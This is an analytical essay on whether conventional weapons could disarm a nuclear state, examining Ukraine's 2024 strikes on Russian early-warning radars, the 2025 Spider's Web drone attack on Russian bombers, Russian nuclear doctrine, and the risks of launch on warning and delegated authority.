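The war in Ukraine supports the view that slow weapons alone do not trigger a nuclear launch. President Zelensky said in August 2026 that Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day and wanted to reach 1,000 (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian drones destroy Russian air defense, radar systems at Yeysk, Millerovo airfields*). A single attack in May used 556 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to any of these raids. However, Ukraine aimed most of the drones at oil facilities and other conventional targets, and Russian leaders had no reason to think that Ukraine could disarm them. The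 raids have also become so routine that an attack on Russia's nuclear forces might at first look like just another raid.

Russian leaders might behave differently once weapons were hitting their missile forces. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov thought that Moscow might respond early with a limited nuclear strike on the United States, or even strike first at American ships and aircraft that seemed to be preparing a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. One reason they gave was Russia's doubts about its own deterrent. A massive nuclear response to a conventional attack would bring massive nuclear retaliation, so Russian planners look for a smaller response that might persuade Washington to stop. Arbatov and his colleagues warned that Washington might not limit its reply.

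### Acton's argument about entanglement

Leaders may also misunderstand the purpose of an attack. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, or of their command systems, so that an attack on one also hits the other. Acton is most concerned about "incidental attacks", in which a strike on a shared sensor or communications link, meant to gain an advantage in a conventional war, also weakens the other side's nuclear command system.

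American warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear attacks but also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ballistic missiles. If those defences were working well in a war over Taiwan, China would have a purely conventional reason to attack the satellites. American leaders would know only that they were losing the sensors they needed to detect a nuclear strike.

Losing the satellites could lead to nuclear use in several ways. American leaders might think a nuclear strike was about to follow, or fear losing the ability to use their own forces. They might also see a last chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war, because their missile defences and attacks on Chinese launchers would be less effective without the satellites.

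The likelihood of this depends partly on how many systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions. The evidence that they do is strong for American satellites but weaker for Russian and Chinese warning radars, which, as Acton acknowledged in 2019, generally could not detect America's existing conventional weapons. An American commander would therefore have had little reason to attack those radars in a conventional war. Boost-glide weapons would create more reason to attack Russia's and perhaps China's warning satellites, because these would become the best means of detecting a conventional attack.

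There is better evidence that states would attack shared systems if they had a reason to. Some Chinese strategists openly recommend attacking American warning satellites in a conventional war. Acton also expects that, if Russia invaded the Baltic states, the United States would strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements. But Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter for Acton and colleagues, think that Americans probably overestimate how likely China is to use anti-satellite weapons. That mistake could itself lead the United States to strike first at Chinese weapons that Beijing did not intend to use.

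The victim could easily misread such an attack. According to Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, Russia might begin its launch procedure if it lost its warning satellites, though it would probably not fire until its radars had confirmed an attack or been destroyed. On their account, the loss of a radar could count as confirmation. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare 2023) describes a similar danger from cyber attacks, because a government that found an intruder in a command network shared by its conventional and nuclear forces might not know which was the target. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its command and warning systems. Acton called the threat disproportionate and doubted that adversaries would believe it.

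The step from misunderstanding to nuclear use is the most disputed. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the idea that leaders would have to "use or lose" their weapons. Leaders could also negotiate, keep fighting with conventional forces, send submarines to sea, disperse mobile launchers or surrender, and any of these would usually be better than a nuclear attack on a country that could retaliate. Kroenig and Massa add that the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan all involved the use of dual-capable systems or threats to them, and none led to a nuclear attack.

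They also doubt that a country would have time to launch before it was hit. If it detected a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, it would have six minutes to verify the threat, inform its leaders, decide, send the order and launch. They write that no nuclear state has automated this response or delegated authority in advance to act that quickly. In their view, entanglement might even help deterrence, because missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads give an attacker more targets to destroy.

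Kroenig and Massa's point about other options is a persuasive reason to doubt that a single damaged satellite would cause a full-scale nuclear launch. The timing argument is weaker because it applies to a weapon on its way to a missile base. A government that had lost a warning sensor might have hours or days to decide what the loss meant. Kroenig and Massa accept that a country with a survivable force, such as Russia, can credibly threaten limited nuclear use, which is the response the Russian specialists considered plausible. They also concede that putting forces on alert or delegating authority could raise the risk of an accident. The danger is therefore greater during a long war, after repeated attacks and with forces already on alert, than after an isolated strike.

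### The 2024 attacks on Russian warning radars

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two sites in Russia's nuclear warning system. The first was at Armavir, east of Crimea, where two Voronezh-DM radars can detect missiles up to about 6,000 kilometres away. *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (RFE/RL, 2024) showed serious damage to the radar buildings. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) concludes that the attack damaged at least one of the radars.

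A few days later, a drone reached a Voronezh-M radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. A Ukrainian intelligence official told RFE/RL that it had flown 1,800 kilometres. At 180 kilometres an hour, the flight would have taken ten hours. In its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 27, 2024* (2024), the Institute for the Study of War reported new burn marks near the radar but could not tell how much damage there was. Satellite images showed no damage to the radar itself.

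It is unclear how much coverage Russia lost, or for how long. The Armavir radars cover areas including the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, while Orsk covers the Middle East and western China. American ICBMs would come from the north, which other radars cover. At worst, Russia may have had to rely on satellites alone for warning of missiles from part of the south, a gap that matters mainly for missiles fired from submarines.

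Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. Acton's calculations, which Liang reports, give this explanation limited support. Armavir could help detect ballistic missiles fired at a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea, and Ukraine had begun using American ballistic missiles there in April. But it could detect drones or aircraft only in unlikely circumstances, and Acton thought it even less plausible that Orsk played a meaningful role in the war. An American official said neither site had supported the war. Ukraine attacked both, although Armavir was at most slightly entangled with the conventional war and Orsk probably not at all.

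Washington formally expressed concern to Kyiv, and an American official said that damage to the radars could harm strategic stability between the United States and Russia. Moscow at first made no official comment on either attack (Bloomberg, 2024). Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, was the first official figure to acknowledge the attacks, and he speculated that the United States might have known about them or even directed them. On 3 June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to prevent the attacks, but no nuclear response followed.

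Russia's restraint fits Kroenig and Massa's view that leaders have better options than nuclear use. But the attacks were a mild test of that view, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow them. Russian leaders would have had to believe that the United States was behind the attacks, as Rogozin suggested, to see them as preparation for a nuclear strike, but Washington had told Kyiv of its objections within days. If American weapons had damaged the same radars during a war between Russia and NATO, Russian leaders would have had much more reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow.

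Ukraine has continued to attack Russian radars, though the strikes reported in October and November 2026 do not appear to include another Voronezh. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026) describes attacks on radars that protected the port of Ust-Luga. Rushton's *Ukrainian military strikes million-dollar Russian radar in Krasnodar Krai, General Staff claim* (2026) reports a strike on a radar worth about $100 million in the region that includes Armavir. The Ukrainian General Staff said such strikes made it harder for Russia to monitor its airspace, which suggests that the target was an air-defence radar.

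A November strike in the Smolensk region comes closer to Acton's concern. Militarnyi's *Defense Intelligence of Ukraine Confirms Strike on Russian Aerospace Surveillance Facility* (2026) identifies the target as MRIK-VKO, a station that monitors air and space. *Moscow braced for Ukraine's ballistic missiles, OSINT analysts say* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Russia had turned the station's radar towards Ukraine by mid-October to cover the path of ballistic missiles flying towards Moscow. Ukraine's General Staff has since said that it is testing its new Sapsan missile on Russian targets. It is unclear whether the station also contributed to nuclear warning, but once Russia had turned the radar, Ukraine had a straightforward conventional reason to destroy it.

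## The 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers and Russia's nuclear threshold

On 1 June 2025, a year after the attacks on Russia's warning radars, Ukraine launched small drones from lorries near several Russian air bases. The operation, called Spider's Web, destroyed about a dozen aircraft, most of them long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Although Ukraine was not trying to disarm Russia, the operation is the closest thing to a real test of the disarming-strike argument, because it destroyed part of a nuclear arsenal with cheap conventional weapons and almost no warning.

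### Lorries, drones and parked bombers

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) spent about 18 months preparing the attack. The SBU smuggled 117 first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by live video, into Russia and launched them from cargo lorries near air bases, according to *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* by Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie of CSIS, a Washington research institute. The drones struck Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia, and Ivanovo and Dyagilevo in European Russia. A fifth group apparently never took off. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'*, Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, mentioned reports that a lorry had caught fire on its way to Ukrainka, a bomber base in the Far East.

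The lorries carried the drones most of the way, so the drones needed only a short range and never had to fly past Russia's border defences. Olenya and Belaya are both more than 1,600 kilometres from Ukraine. In *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, Starchak (2025) explains that Russian commanders had moved bombers to these two bases after repeated attacks on Engels, a main bomber base much closer to Ukraine. They had few alternatives, because only about a quarter of Russia's roughly 100 military airfields have runways long enough for heavy bombers, and only four could house them permanently.

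The bombers also stood close together in the open. Podvig points out that New START allowed shelters, although some people on social media blamed the treaty for their absence. Starchak mainly blames inertia. Russian planners left the bombers exposed partly because they assumed that no one would risk a nuclear response by attacking them. Commanders also disliked hangars because they slow take-off and tie bombers to the few bases that have them.

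### How much of the attack was autonomous?

Dahlgren and MacKenzie wrote soon after the attack that the drones "independently located and struck targets" using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. The Security Service of Ukraine describes a smaller role for AI in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, saying that the operation combined AI with manual control and that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal.

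The videos fit the SBU's account better. Tochnyi's *Delving into "Operation Spider's Web"*, an analysis of the footage and satellite images, points to late steering corrections and overcorrections, which are typical of a human pilot using a delayed video link. President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator, and Podvig cites reports that the operators chose the targets. The attack therefore used many separately piloted drones rather than a swarm in Kallenborn's sense, despite the title of the CSIS article.

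AI also seems to have done little for the drones that lost contact. Only 41 video clips are available from the 117 drones, and Tochnyi thinks the most likely reason is that some of the control stations lost their connection to the Russian mobile phone network. The AI was supposed to take over when this happened. But satellite images show only about a dozen wrecks in all, so the 76 drones without footage probably achieved little on their own. Tochnyi can't rule out damage that the images don't show.

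The attack would probably have worked without AI, since the targets were huge, stationary and easy for a pilot to recognise. Better autonomy would matter more in a second attempt, because the attacker would no longer need an operator for every drone or a phone network that the defender can switch off.

### How many aircraft did Russia lose?

The SBU said that it had hit 41 aircraft, most of them beyond repair. It also claimed to have struck 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers (Jennings, *Ukraine conflict*, Janes). Other estimates are lower. A senior NATO official estimated that 10 to 13 planes were destroyed (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes*, 2025). *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) combines official statements with imagery, and *Operation Spiderweb* (The Insider) gives an early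 count from satellite and drone footage. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann cites a count by Janes in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (Missile Matters).

| Estimate | Destroyed | All aircraft hit or attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | "most" of those hit | 41 |
| NATO official | 10–13 | about 40 |
| American officials, cited by Liang | around 10 | not given |
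| Liang | 12 | not given |
| Tochnyi | 12 | 25 |
| The Insider | 15 | up to 23 |
| Janes, cited by Missile Matters | at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged | not given |

Liang and Tochnyi both count 12 wrecked aircraft: seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and one An-12 transport. Ukrainian sources themselves later reported "at least 13" destroyed aircraft.

The 34 per cent figure probably comes from dividing all 41 aircraft by a fleet of about 120 bombers. But the SBU's list of targets includes transport, tanker and radar aircraft, which do not carry cruise missiles. CSIS puts Russia's fleet at 126 bombers, so the 11 bombers that both Liang and Tochnyi count as destroyed are about 9 per cent of it. Only the Tu-95MS and Tu-160 count as strategic nuclear bombers. Russia had about 65 of these and lost seven, or 11 per cent.

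Some of the aircraft the drones struck were not in use. Tochnyi found moss and missing parts on some of the Tu-22M3s, and one of the radar aircraft had not moved for years. But at Olenya, crews seemed to be preparing the Tu-95s for flight, and one had a cruise missile under its wing. Hoffmann therefore thinks Ukraine hit the most active part of the fleet, which would make the loss more serious than it looks from the percentages.

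Counting the wrecks took several days, even though they lay on open concrete. Clouds covered Olenya, so only radar satellites could image it at first. At Belaya, radar images suggested that the attack had destroyed or damaged at least four Tu-95MS bombers. According to TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*, sharper photographs then showed three destroyed. An attacker that had to decide within hours whether to strike again would have had only the less detailed radar images.

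### Russia's stated conditions for using nuclear weapons

In June 2020, Russia published its nuclear doctrine, which CNA translated as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020). In November 2024, President Putin approved a revised version, which the Russian Foreign Ministry published as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Three of the conditions for nuclear use bear on conventional attacks.

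| Type of attack | 2020 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| On critical state or military sites | if their loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response | essentially the same |
| Conventional aggression in general | if it threatens "the very existence of the state" | if it creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Massed attack from the air | launch of ballistic missiles only | also a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the border |

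The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* describes the lower threshold for nuclear use in response to conventional aggression. Putin had announced the condition about massed attacks two months earlier. Militarnyi's *Putin Threatens with Nuclear Response to Conventional Drone Attacks* quotes him saying that Russia would consider nuclear use once it had "reliable information" about the launch of such an attack. Russia might use nuclear weapons in any of these circumstances, but none of them obliges it to.

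Specialists disagree about whether Spider's Web met the conditions. Dahlgren and MacKenzie think it met the first, which covers attacks on sites "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Podvig disagrees because he thinks the attack threatened neither Russia's sovereignty nor its ability to retaliate. He writes that bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation.

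Podvig's reading fits the wording better. Russia has about 200 deployed bomber weapons, or roughly three for each heavy bomber, so the seven lost aircraft could have carried about 21, just over 1 per cent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads. Russia does not normally keep these weapons on the aircraft, so they survived the attack and other bombers could carry them.

The condition on massed attacks did not strictly apply either, because the drones took off inside Russia and crossed no border in flight. Ukraine's mass raids with long-range drones fit that condition much more closely, but they have not brought a nuclear response. So the published conditions are a poor guide to when Moscow would use nuclear weapons.

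### What Russia did

Russia's defence ministry said it had repelled attacks in three regions, but admitted that aircraft had caught fire in Murmansk and Irkutsk. Russian media gave the operation little coverage. On 4 June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to help prevent further escalation, while the foreign ministry's spokesperson accused the West of supporting the attack. Putin told President Trump by phone that Russia would respond.

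Russia responded by attacking Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles. Even this is hard to distinguish from the normal course of the war, since Russia had sent 472 drones against Ukraine the night before Spider's Web. CSIS found no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

Moscow had shown similar restraint in the summer of 2023, when it issued only routine statements after Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable Tu-22M3 bombers. It reacted more strongly in November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia. Moscow then launched a nuclear-capable intermediate-range ballistic missile at Ukraine, though the missile did not carry a nuclear warhead. CSIS concludes that Moscow reacts more sharply to Western involvement than to Ukrainian attacks on nuclear-capable aircraft.

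### Did nuclear deterrence fail?

Rose Gottemoeller, the former New START negotiator, thinks Russia's nuclear deterrent failed, at least against conventional attack. In her 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, she argues that the most important thing about Spider's Web was that it could happen at all. Moscow had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces might bring a nuclear response, and Kyiv attacked anyway. In her view, Russia's ambiguity turned out to be "a cover for caution".

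Gottemoeller sees the same pattern elsewhere. Iran and its allies have repeatedly attacked Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons, and in March 2026 Iran targeted the Israeli reactor at Dimona, which produces plutonium. India and Pakistan attacked each other in May 2025 even though both have nuclear weapons. She worries that empty threats either weaken deterrence or put leaders under great pressure to carry them out. She therefore trusts deterrence by denial more, which means convincing an enemy that an attack would fail.

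Hoffmann gives a less alarming explanation. Bombers make up only about a tenth of Russia's strategic delivery vehicles, and most planners expect them to be destroyed first in a nuclear war. They are easy to damage, are parked together on a few airfields, and take hours to reach their targets. Russia relies on submarines and mobile ICBMs for retaliation, so Ukraine attacked the part of Russia's nuclear force whose loss mattered least. Hoffmann thinks destroying a missile submarine in port would have been a far more serious step.

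Starchak adds that the bombers had effectively become conventional weapons, because Russia had used them to fire cruise missiles in Syria and then in Ukraine. Kyiv therefore had an ordinary military reason to destroy them. On this view, Ukraine did not endanger Russia's nuclear deterrent, so the nuclear threat meant to protect that deterrent did not fail.

The two accounts are compatible. Russia clearly wanted its nuclear warnings to protect the bombers, and they did not. But their failure shows only that a threat to start a nuclear war over a few bombers was hard to believe. A threat to retaliate after losing most of its missiles would be much more credible, because Russia would have far more at stake. Gottemoeller herself thinks deterrence between Russia and the United States still holds, since each has about 4,000 nuclear weapons and neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

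Another argument is that Russia's threats made the attack more likely. *What Ukraine's Drone Attack Means for Nuclear Deterrence* (Erath, 2025) suggests that leaders in Kyiv felt safer with fewer Russian aircraft able to deliver a nuclear weapon. This may have been one motive, but Russia has hundreds of other delivery systems. A simpler and more convincing reason is that the bombers regularly fired missiles at Ukrainian cities.

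### From bombers to missiles

The attack provides almost no evidence that small drones could destroy missiles in silos. At Belaya, one drone hit an earth-covered aircraft shelter and left only superficial burn marks, according to Tochnyi. A missile silo is far stronger than an aircraft shelter.

Liang describes reports that spring by *Der Spiegel* and Danwatch that are more relevant to silos than the drone attack. According to the reports, Russian contractors had put sensitive documents, including blueprints of ICBM silos, on a public procurement website as late as September 2024. Such leaks could help an attacker predict whether a conventional missile would disable a silo.

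Mobile launchers in their garrisons are more like the parked bombers, since they are easy to find and damage. Starchak warns that similar operations might target missile systems or submarines in port. Ukraine has not tried this, but that is weak evidence that it would fail, because, as Podvig notes, destroying a missile site would not help Ukraine on the battlefield.

Launchers would be harder to destroy than bombers because they can drive away, while bombers depend on a few long runways. An attempt to disarm Russia would also have to succeed everywhere at once. Ukraine apparently sent drones towards five bases, but only two are certain to have lost aircraft. If an attacker had the same two-in-five chance at each garrison, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding at seven garrisons would be about 1 in 600. The drones also destroyed only some of the aircraft at those two bases,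 Olenya and Belaya, whereas a disarming strike would have to destroy nearly every launcher.

An attacker could instead destroy a few weapons at a time, with each attack too small to justify a nuclear response. This is roughly what has happened to Russia's bombers since 2022. It would be a poor way to disarm a country, because the defender can disperse, protect or replace its weapons between attacks. But it exposes a gap in Russia's doctrine, since no single loss in such a campaign would necessarily disrupt retaliation.

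### Would Russia be as restrained towards the United States?

Russia's restraint towards Ukraine is weak evidence about how it would treat the United States. Starchak attributes this restraint to Russia's nuclear doctrine, which he says has always been aimed at the United States and at preventing a global war, so attacks in a local conventional war do not trigger it. If that is right, Russia could respond very differently if the United States inflicted the same losses.

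Moscow might also treat even a small American attack as the start of a much larger one, because the United States could follow it with a nuclear attack. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to use after Spider's Web or the strikes on the warning radars.

The accusations of Western support complicate this argument slightly. If Russian officials believed that the West had helped plan Spider's Web, they still chose a conventional response. But they may not have believed it, and Podvig thinks Ukraine needed no special American intelligence. Even if they did, helping Ukraine is a much smaller step than attacking Russia directly. The date may also have encouraged restraint, since the operation came on the eve of ceasefire talks in Istanbul, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web*.

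Russia was less restrained earlier in the war. Gottemoeller writes that Putin "evidently came close" to using tactical nuclear weapons in 2022 to stop a rout of Russian troops in southeastern Ukraine. She credits advice from his commanders and pressure from China, India and probably Washington with preventing it. If she is right, the prospect of battlefield defeat brought Russia closer to nuclear use than the loss of nuclear-capable bombers did.

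### Russian bombers move east

Russia has protected its bombers from Ukraine mostly by moving them. The Insider's *Less than half of Russia's prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers* (2026) reports that satellite images from 19 October show 37 Tu-95MS at Ukrainka, about 6,000 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and none at Engels. In November, Defense Express' *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base* reported ten Tu-160s there as well, all apparently in the open.

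The bombers still take part in the war after the move. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* cites a televised interview in which a Ukrainian air force spokesman said they can return to European Russia within half a day to prepare another strike. But each mission now involves thousands of kilometres of extra flying, which adds wear to airframes more than 30 years old. The move may also have weakened nuclear deterrence. The bombers are harder for Ukraine to reach, but a more powerful enemy could now destroy nearly all of them by attacking one base.

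The Insider counts only 24 Tu-95MS bombers as operational, out of 55 at the start of the full-scale invasion. Spider's Web destroyed seven of the other 31 and damaged one. Another 19 are inactive or withdrawn, and later attacks, a crash and earlier damage account for the remaining four. Age and maintenance have apparently taken more of these bombers out of service than the drones did.

Building shelters has taken longer. In July 2025, The Moscow Times' *Russia builds protective bunkers at airbases after Ukraine's Spider's Web drone strikes* described dozens of new shelters and hangars at two bases. In November 2026, RFE/RL's *The Coverup* showed hardened shelters at more bases. These mainly protect smaller combat aircraft. Work on bomber shelters at Engels reportedly began in April 2025, before Spider's Web, and TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers*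 counted at least 17 under construction in June 2026. But Lrytas' *Ant asfalto nupieštų siluetų neužteko* (2026) reported that a photograph from 12 October showed only three hangar frames standing.

Even fairly weak shelters could stop small drones and hide which hangars contain aircraft. Replacing lost bombers is much harder than building shelters, since Russia produces about one strategic bomber a year. Starchak expected that Moscow might instead strengthen its missile or submarine forces, when inspectors could no longer check what it was doing.

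### American bombers remain in the open

The day after the attack, General David Allvin, then the US Air Force chief of staff, asked what would happen if someone did the same to the United States. Bombers matter more to the American arsenal than to the Russian one, accounting for about 18 per cent of deployed strategic warheads compared with 11 per cent. US submarines could still retaliate if the country lost every bomber.

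CSIS judged in June 2025 that American forces abroad had early systems for stopping small drones, but that comprehensive protection at home was much further off. Besides equipment, defending a base inside the United States requires coordination between the military, civil aviation authorities and local governments, and in some cases new legal powers. The Army was buying 690 Coyote interceptors that year at $130,000 each, about 260 times the $500 price of a drone cited by an analyst whom Gottemoeller quotes.

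Since then, the United States has improved protection for its aircraft less visibly than Russia has. In June 2026, TWZ reported that the United States still had robust aircraft shelters at only a few bases abroad, and that drones had recently swarmed over Barksdale, a B-52 base in Louisiana, while the bombers stood outside. After B-1B bombers left a British base in October, Trevithick (2026) wrote in *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat* that it might take a disaster to make the Air Force build cover for its aircraft. Later that month, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Hardened Shelters Critical To Survival Of USAF's Tanker Fleet* on an independent study that called for shelters for refuelling aircraft. Without these aircraft, American bombers could reach far fewer targets.

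## Whether fear of a disarming strike is itself destabilising

Fear of a disarming strike could be destabilising even if no one can carry one out, because governments react to the dangers they perceive. Russia moved many of its bombers thousands of kilometres east after attacks that came nowhere near disarming it.

Arguments on this subject often treat three separate claims as one: that conventional weapons could disarm a nuclear state, that governments believe they could, and that this belief makes nuclear war more likely. The third claim depends on the second, and it can be true even if the first is false. If Russian leaders wrongly think that the United States could destroy their missiles, they have the same reasons to raise their alert level as they would if they were right. A weakness they had not noticed would not frighten them, although it might tempt an attacker who had noticed it.

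States judge their vulnerability partly by what the other side's strategists publish. Bracken (2026) writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones, can now track and destroy mobile targets, including many missiles. One of Bracken's examples is an insurer's phone app that can identify drivers by how they drive. This is weak evidence that anyone can find a launcher, because missile crews do not install apps from their enemy. But a planner in Moscow or Beijing who reads such claims from a well-known American strategist may still worry.

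### Use them or lose them

The most direct danger is that a frightened government fires first. Suppose it thinks an attack is coming with probability *p*. Let *D* be its expected loss if it waits and the attack comes, and *F* its expected loss if it fires first. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, firing first looks better only when

*p* > *F*/*D*.

Suppose the government rates the harm from nuclear retaliation at 100 and the harm from losing its missiles, *D*, at 60, because its rival could then dictate terms. A full-scale first strike on a country with submarines at sea would bring retaliation, so *F*, the expected harm from firing first, is 100, and the government should wait even if it is certain that the attack is coming. But if it thought a limited nuclear strike had an even chance of stopping the attack without retaliation, *F* would fall to 50, and it might fire once it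 was more than 83 per cent sure that the attack was coming. A leader who expected to die in the attack might put *D* at 100 as well, and the threshold would then fall to 50 per cent.

*D* also depends on whether the attack would work. If leaders thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of disarming them, *D* would be about 6, and they would have no reason to fire even if they were certain the attack was coming. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government would have to be very frightened before this pressure mattered, and why limited nuclear use is a more likely result than an all-out attack.

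No state has ever used nuclear weapons because it feared a disarming strike, so the best evidence comes from games. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system was open to cyber attack, some that they had a secret way into the rival's system, some both, and some neither.

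Vulnerable teams were more inclined to delegate launch authority or hand it to automated systems, but they did not rush to fire. Teams with a way into the rival's system behaved more dangerously, because overconfidence led them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of these teams chose to launch a nuclear attack (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*).

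The players were not heads of government and had nothing real to lose, and a flaw in a computer network is less alarming than missiles in the air. Still, the result is a reason to worry about an attacker's overconfidence in a new technology at least as much as a defender's fear of it.

### Russian fear after 2017

A 2025 RUSI study provides the fullest evidence that a major power has this fear. It argues that Russian concern about American counterforce became much more acute after 2017. Several American decisions contributed. About 400 submarine warheads could already destroy hardened targets, and new fuzes were expected to give about 800 more that ability. The United States also developed a low-yield warhead for its submarine missiles. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had kept Europe free of ground-launched missiles that could reach Moscow from eastern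 Germany in about five minutes.

Russian officers feared a strike that combined these weapons with conventional missiles. RUSI calls the American capability "perceived (but arguably not real)". It offers better evidence for the perception than for any effect on policy. Articles about counterforce attacks became more common in the Russian journal *Military Thought* between 2019 and 2023, rising sharply after 2020. A former Pentagon official told RUSI that Chinese officers had raised the same concern about Russia's forces in unofficial talks.

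The study's most important argument is about "dosing", the Russian idea of using a few nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent into stopping. A small strike makes sense only if Russia is confident that its main force would survive the response. If Moscow thinks the United States might respond by trying to disarm it, a small strike would lose the advantage of surprise and leave most Russian missiles exposed. Russia would then have reason either to use no nuclear weapons or to use many at once against the bases, ships and launchers that threaten it.

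Better air defences add to the problem. Ukraine says it has intercepted about 67 per cent of Russia's main types of cruise missile. Against a defence that good, Russia would have to launch six nuclear-armed missiles for a 90 per cent chance that at least one arrived. On average two would arrive, and there would be almost a one-in-three chance of three or more arriving, so a strike meant as a single warning shot could easily become much larger. But NATO's air defences in Europe are too thin at present for this to be an acute problem for Russia.

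RUSI found no text in which Russia openly admits to losing the option of limited nuclear use, so it infers the loss from other changes. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine dropped language about flexible use. In 2018 Moscow announced new weapons that are hard to stop or to destroy in a first strike, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Russia is also close to keeping a cruise-missile submarine near the American coast all year, which would occupy all five of its modern boats of that type.

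Each of these has another possible explanation. Work on several of the weapons began years earlier, after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. Some former American officials think the submarine patrols are mainly for prestige, though RUSI replies that occasional patrols would bring prestige at much lower cost. Officers who write about threats may also want money for their own service. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missiles, has dismissed the idea that an enemy could disarm Russia and said the danger was to lesser nuclear powers.

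The study, funded by the US military's European Command, suggests that NATO could use Russia's fear to discourage it from threatening limited nuclear use. RUSI accepts that if Russia doubts it can control escalation, it may be less willing to start a war but more likely to use nuclear weapons on a large scale if one begins. If, for example, fear halved the yearly chance of war from 2 to 1 per cent but raised the chance that a war became nuclear from 10 to 30 per cent, the yearly chance of nuclear war would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent.

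### Higher alert and wider authority to launch

A government that fears losing its missiles can also prepare to fire them faster. When the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet leaders thought the missiles could kill them in Moscow with almost no warning. According to RUSI, the Soviet Union responded by moving to launch on warning. It had put its first warning satellites into service only a year earlier, so it may have adopted the policy partly because the satellites had just made it practical.

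That autumn, Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike had contributed to the scare. Officials had mostly fed it data that confirmed their suspicions, so its results repeated those suspicions but seemed more authoritative because a computer had calculated them. Historians still disagree about how close the episode came to war. But NATO was not planning an attack, which makes this the clearest case of forces going on alert because of a false belief.

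A state that is vulnerable to a disarming strike can accept that risk without adopting launch on warning. China did so for decades with a small and vulnerable arsenal, apparently because its leaders assumed that even a small chance of retaliation would deter an attack. It now seems to be changing its approach.

American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. A government might do this as insurance against a surprise attack, or to intimidate an opponent by making nuclear use harder to control. Insurance is the more plausible motive in Eisenhower's case, because he kept his instructions secret and an opponent cannot be intimidated by an arrangement it does not know about.

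Delegating launch authority as insurance against a disarming strike raises the risk of unauthorised or mistaken use. If ten commanders can each launch, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so wrongly during a crisis, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a review of both sides of this debate for the *Texas National Security Review*, Horowitz (2026) warns that AI could make delegation and launch on warning more attractive simply by speeding up conventional war, because leaders might fear losing before they had time to decide anything.

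### Automated retaliation

The best-known step towards automation is Russia's Perimeter system, which can pass launch authority to a crew in a bunker if the leadership stops responding. Valery Yarynich, a former officer who worked on it, argued that it made leaders less likely to fire in haste. A leader who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Automation can therefore ease the pressure to fire early while adding a new risk of accident.

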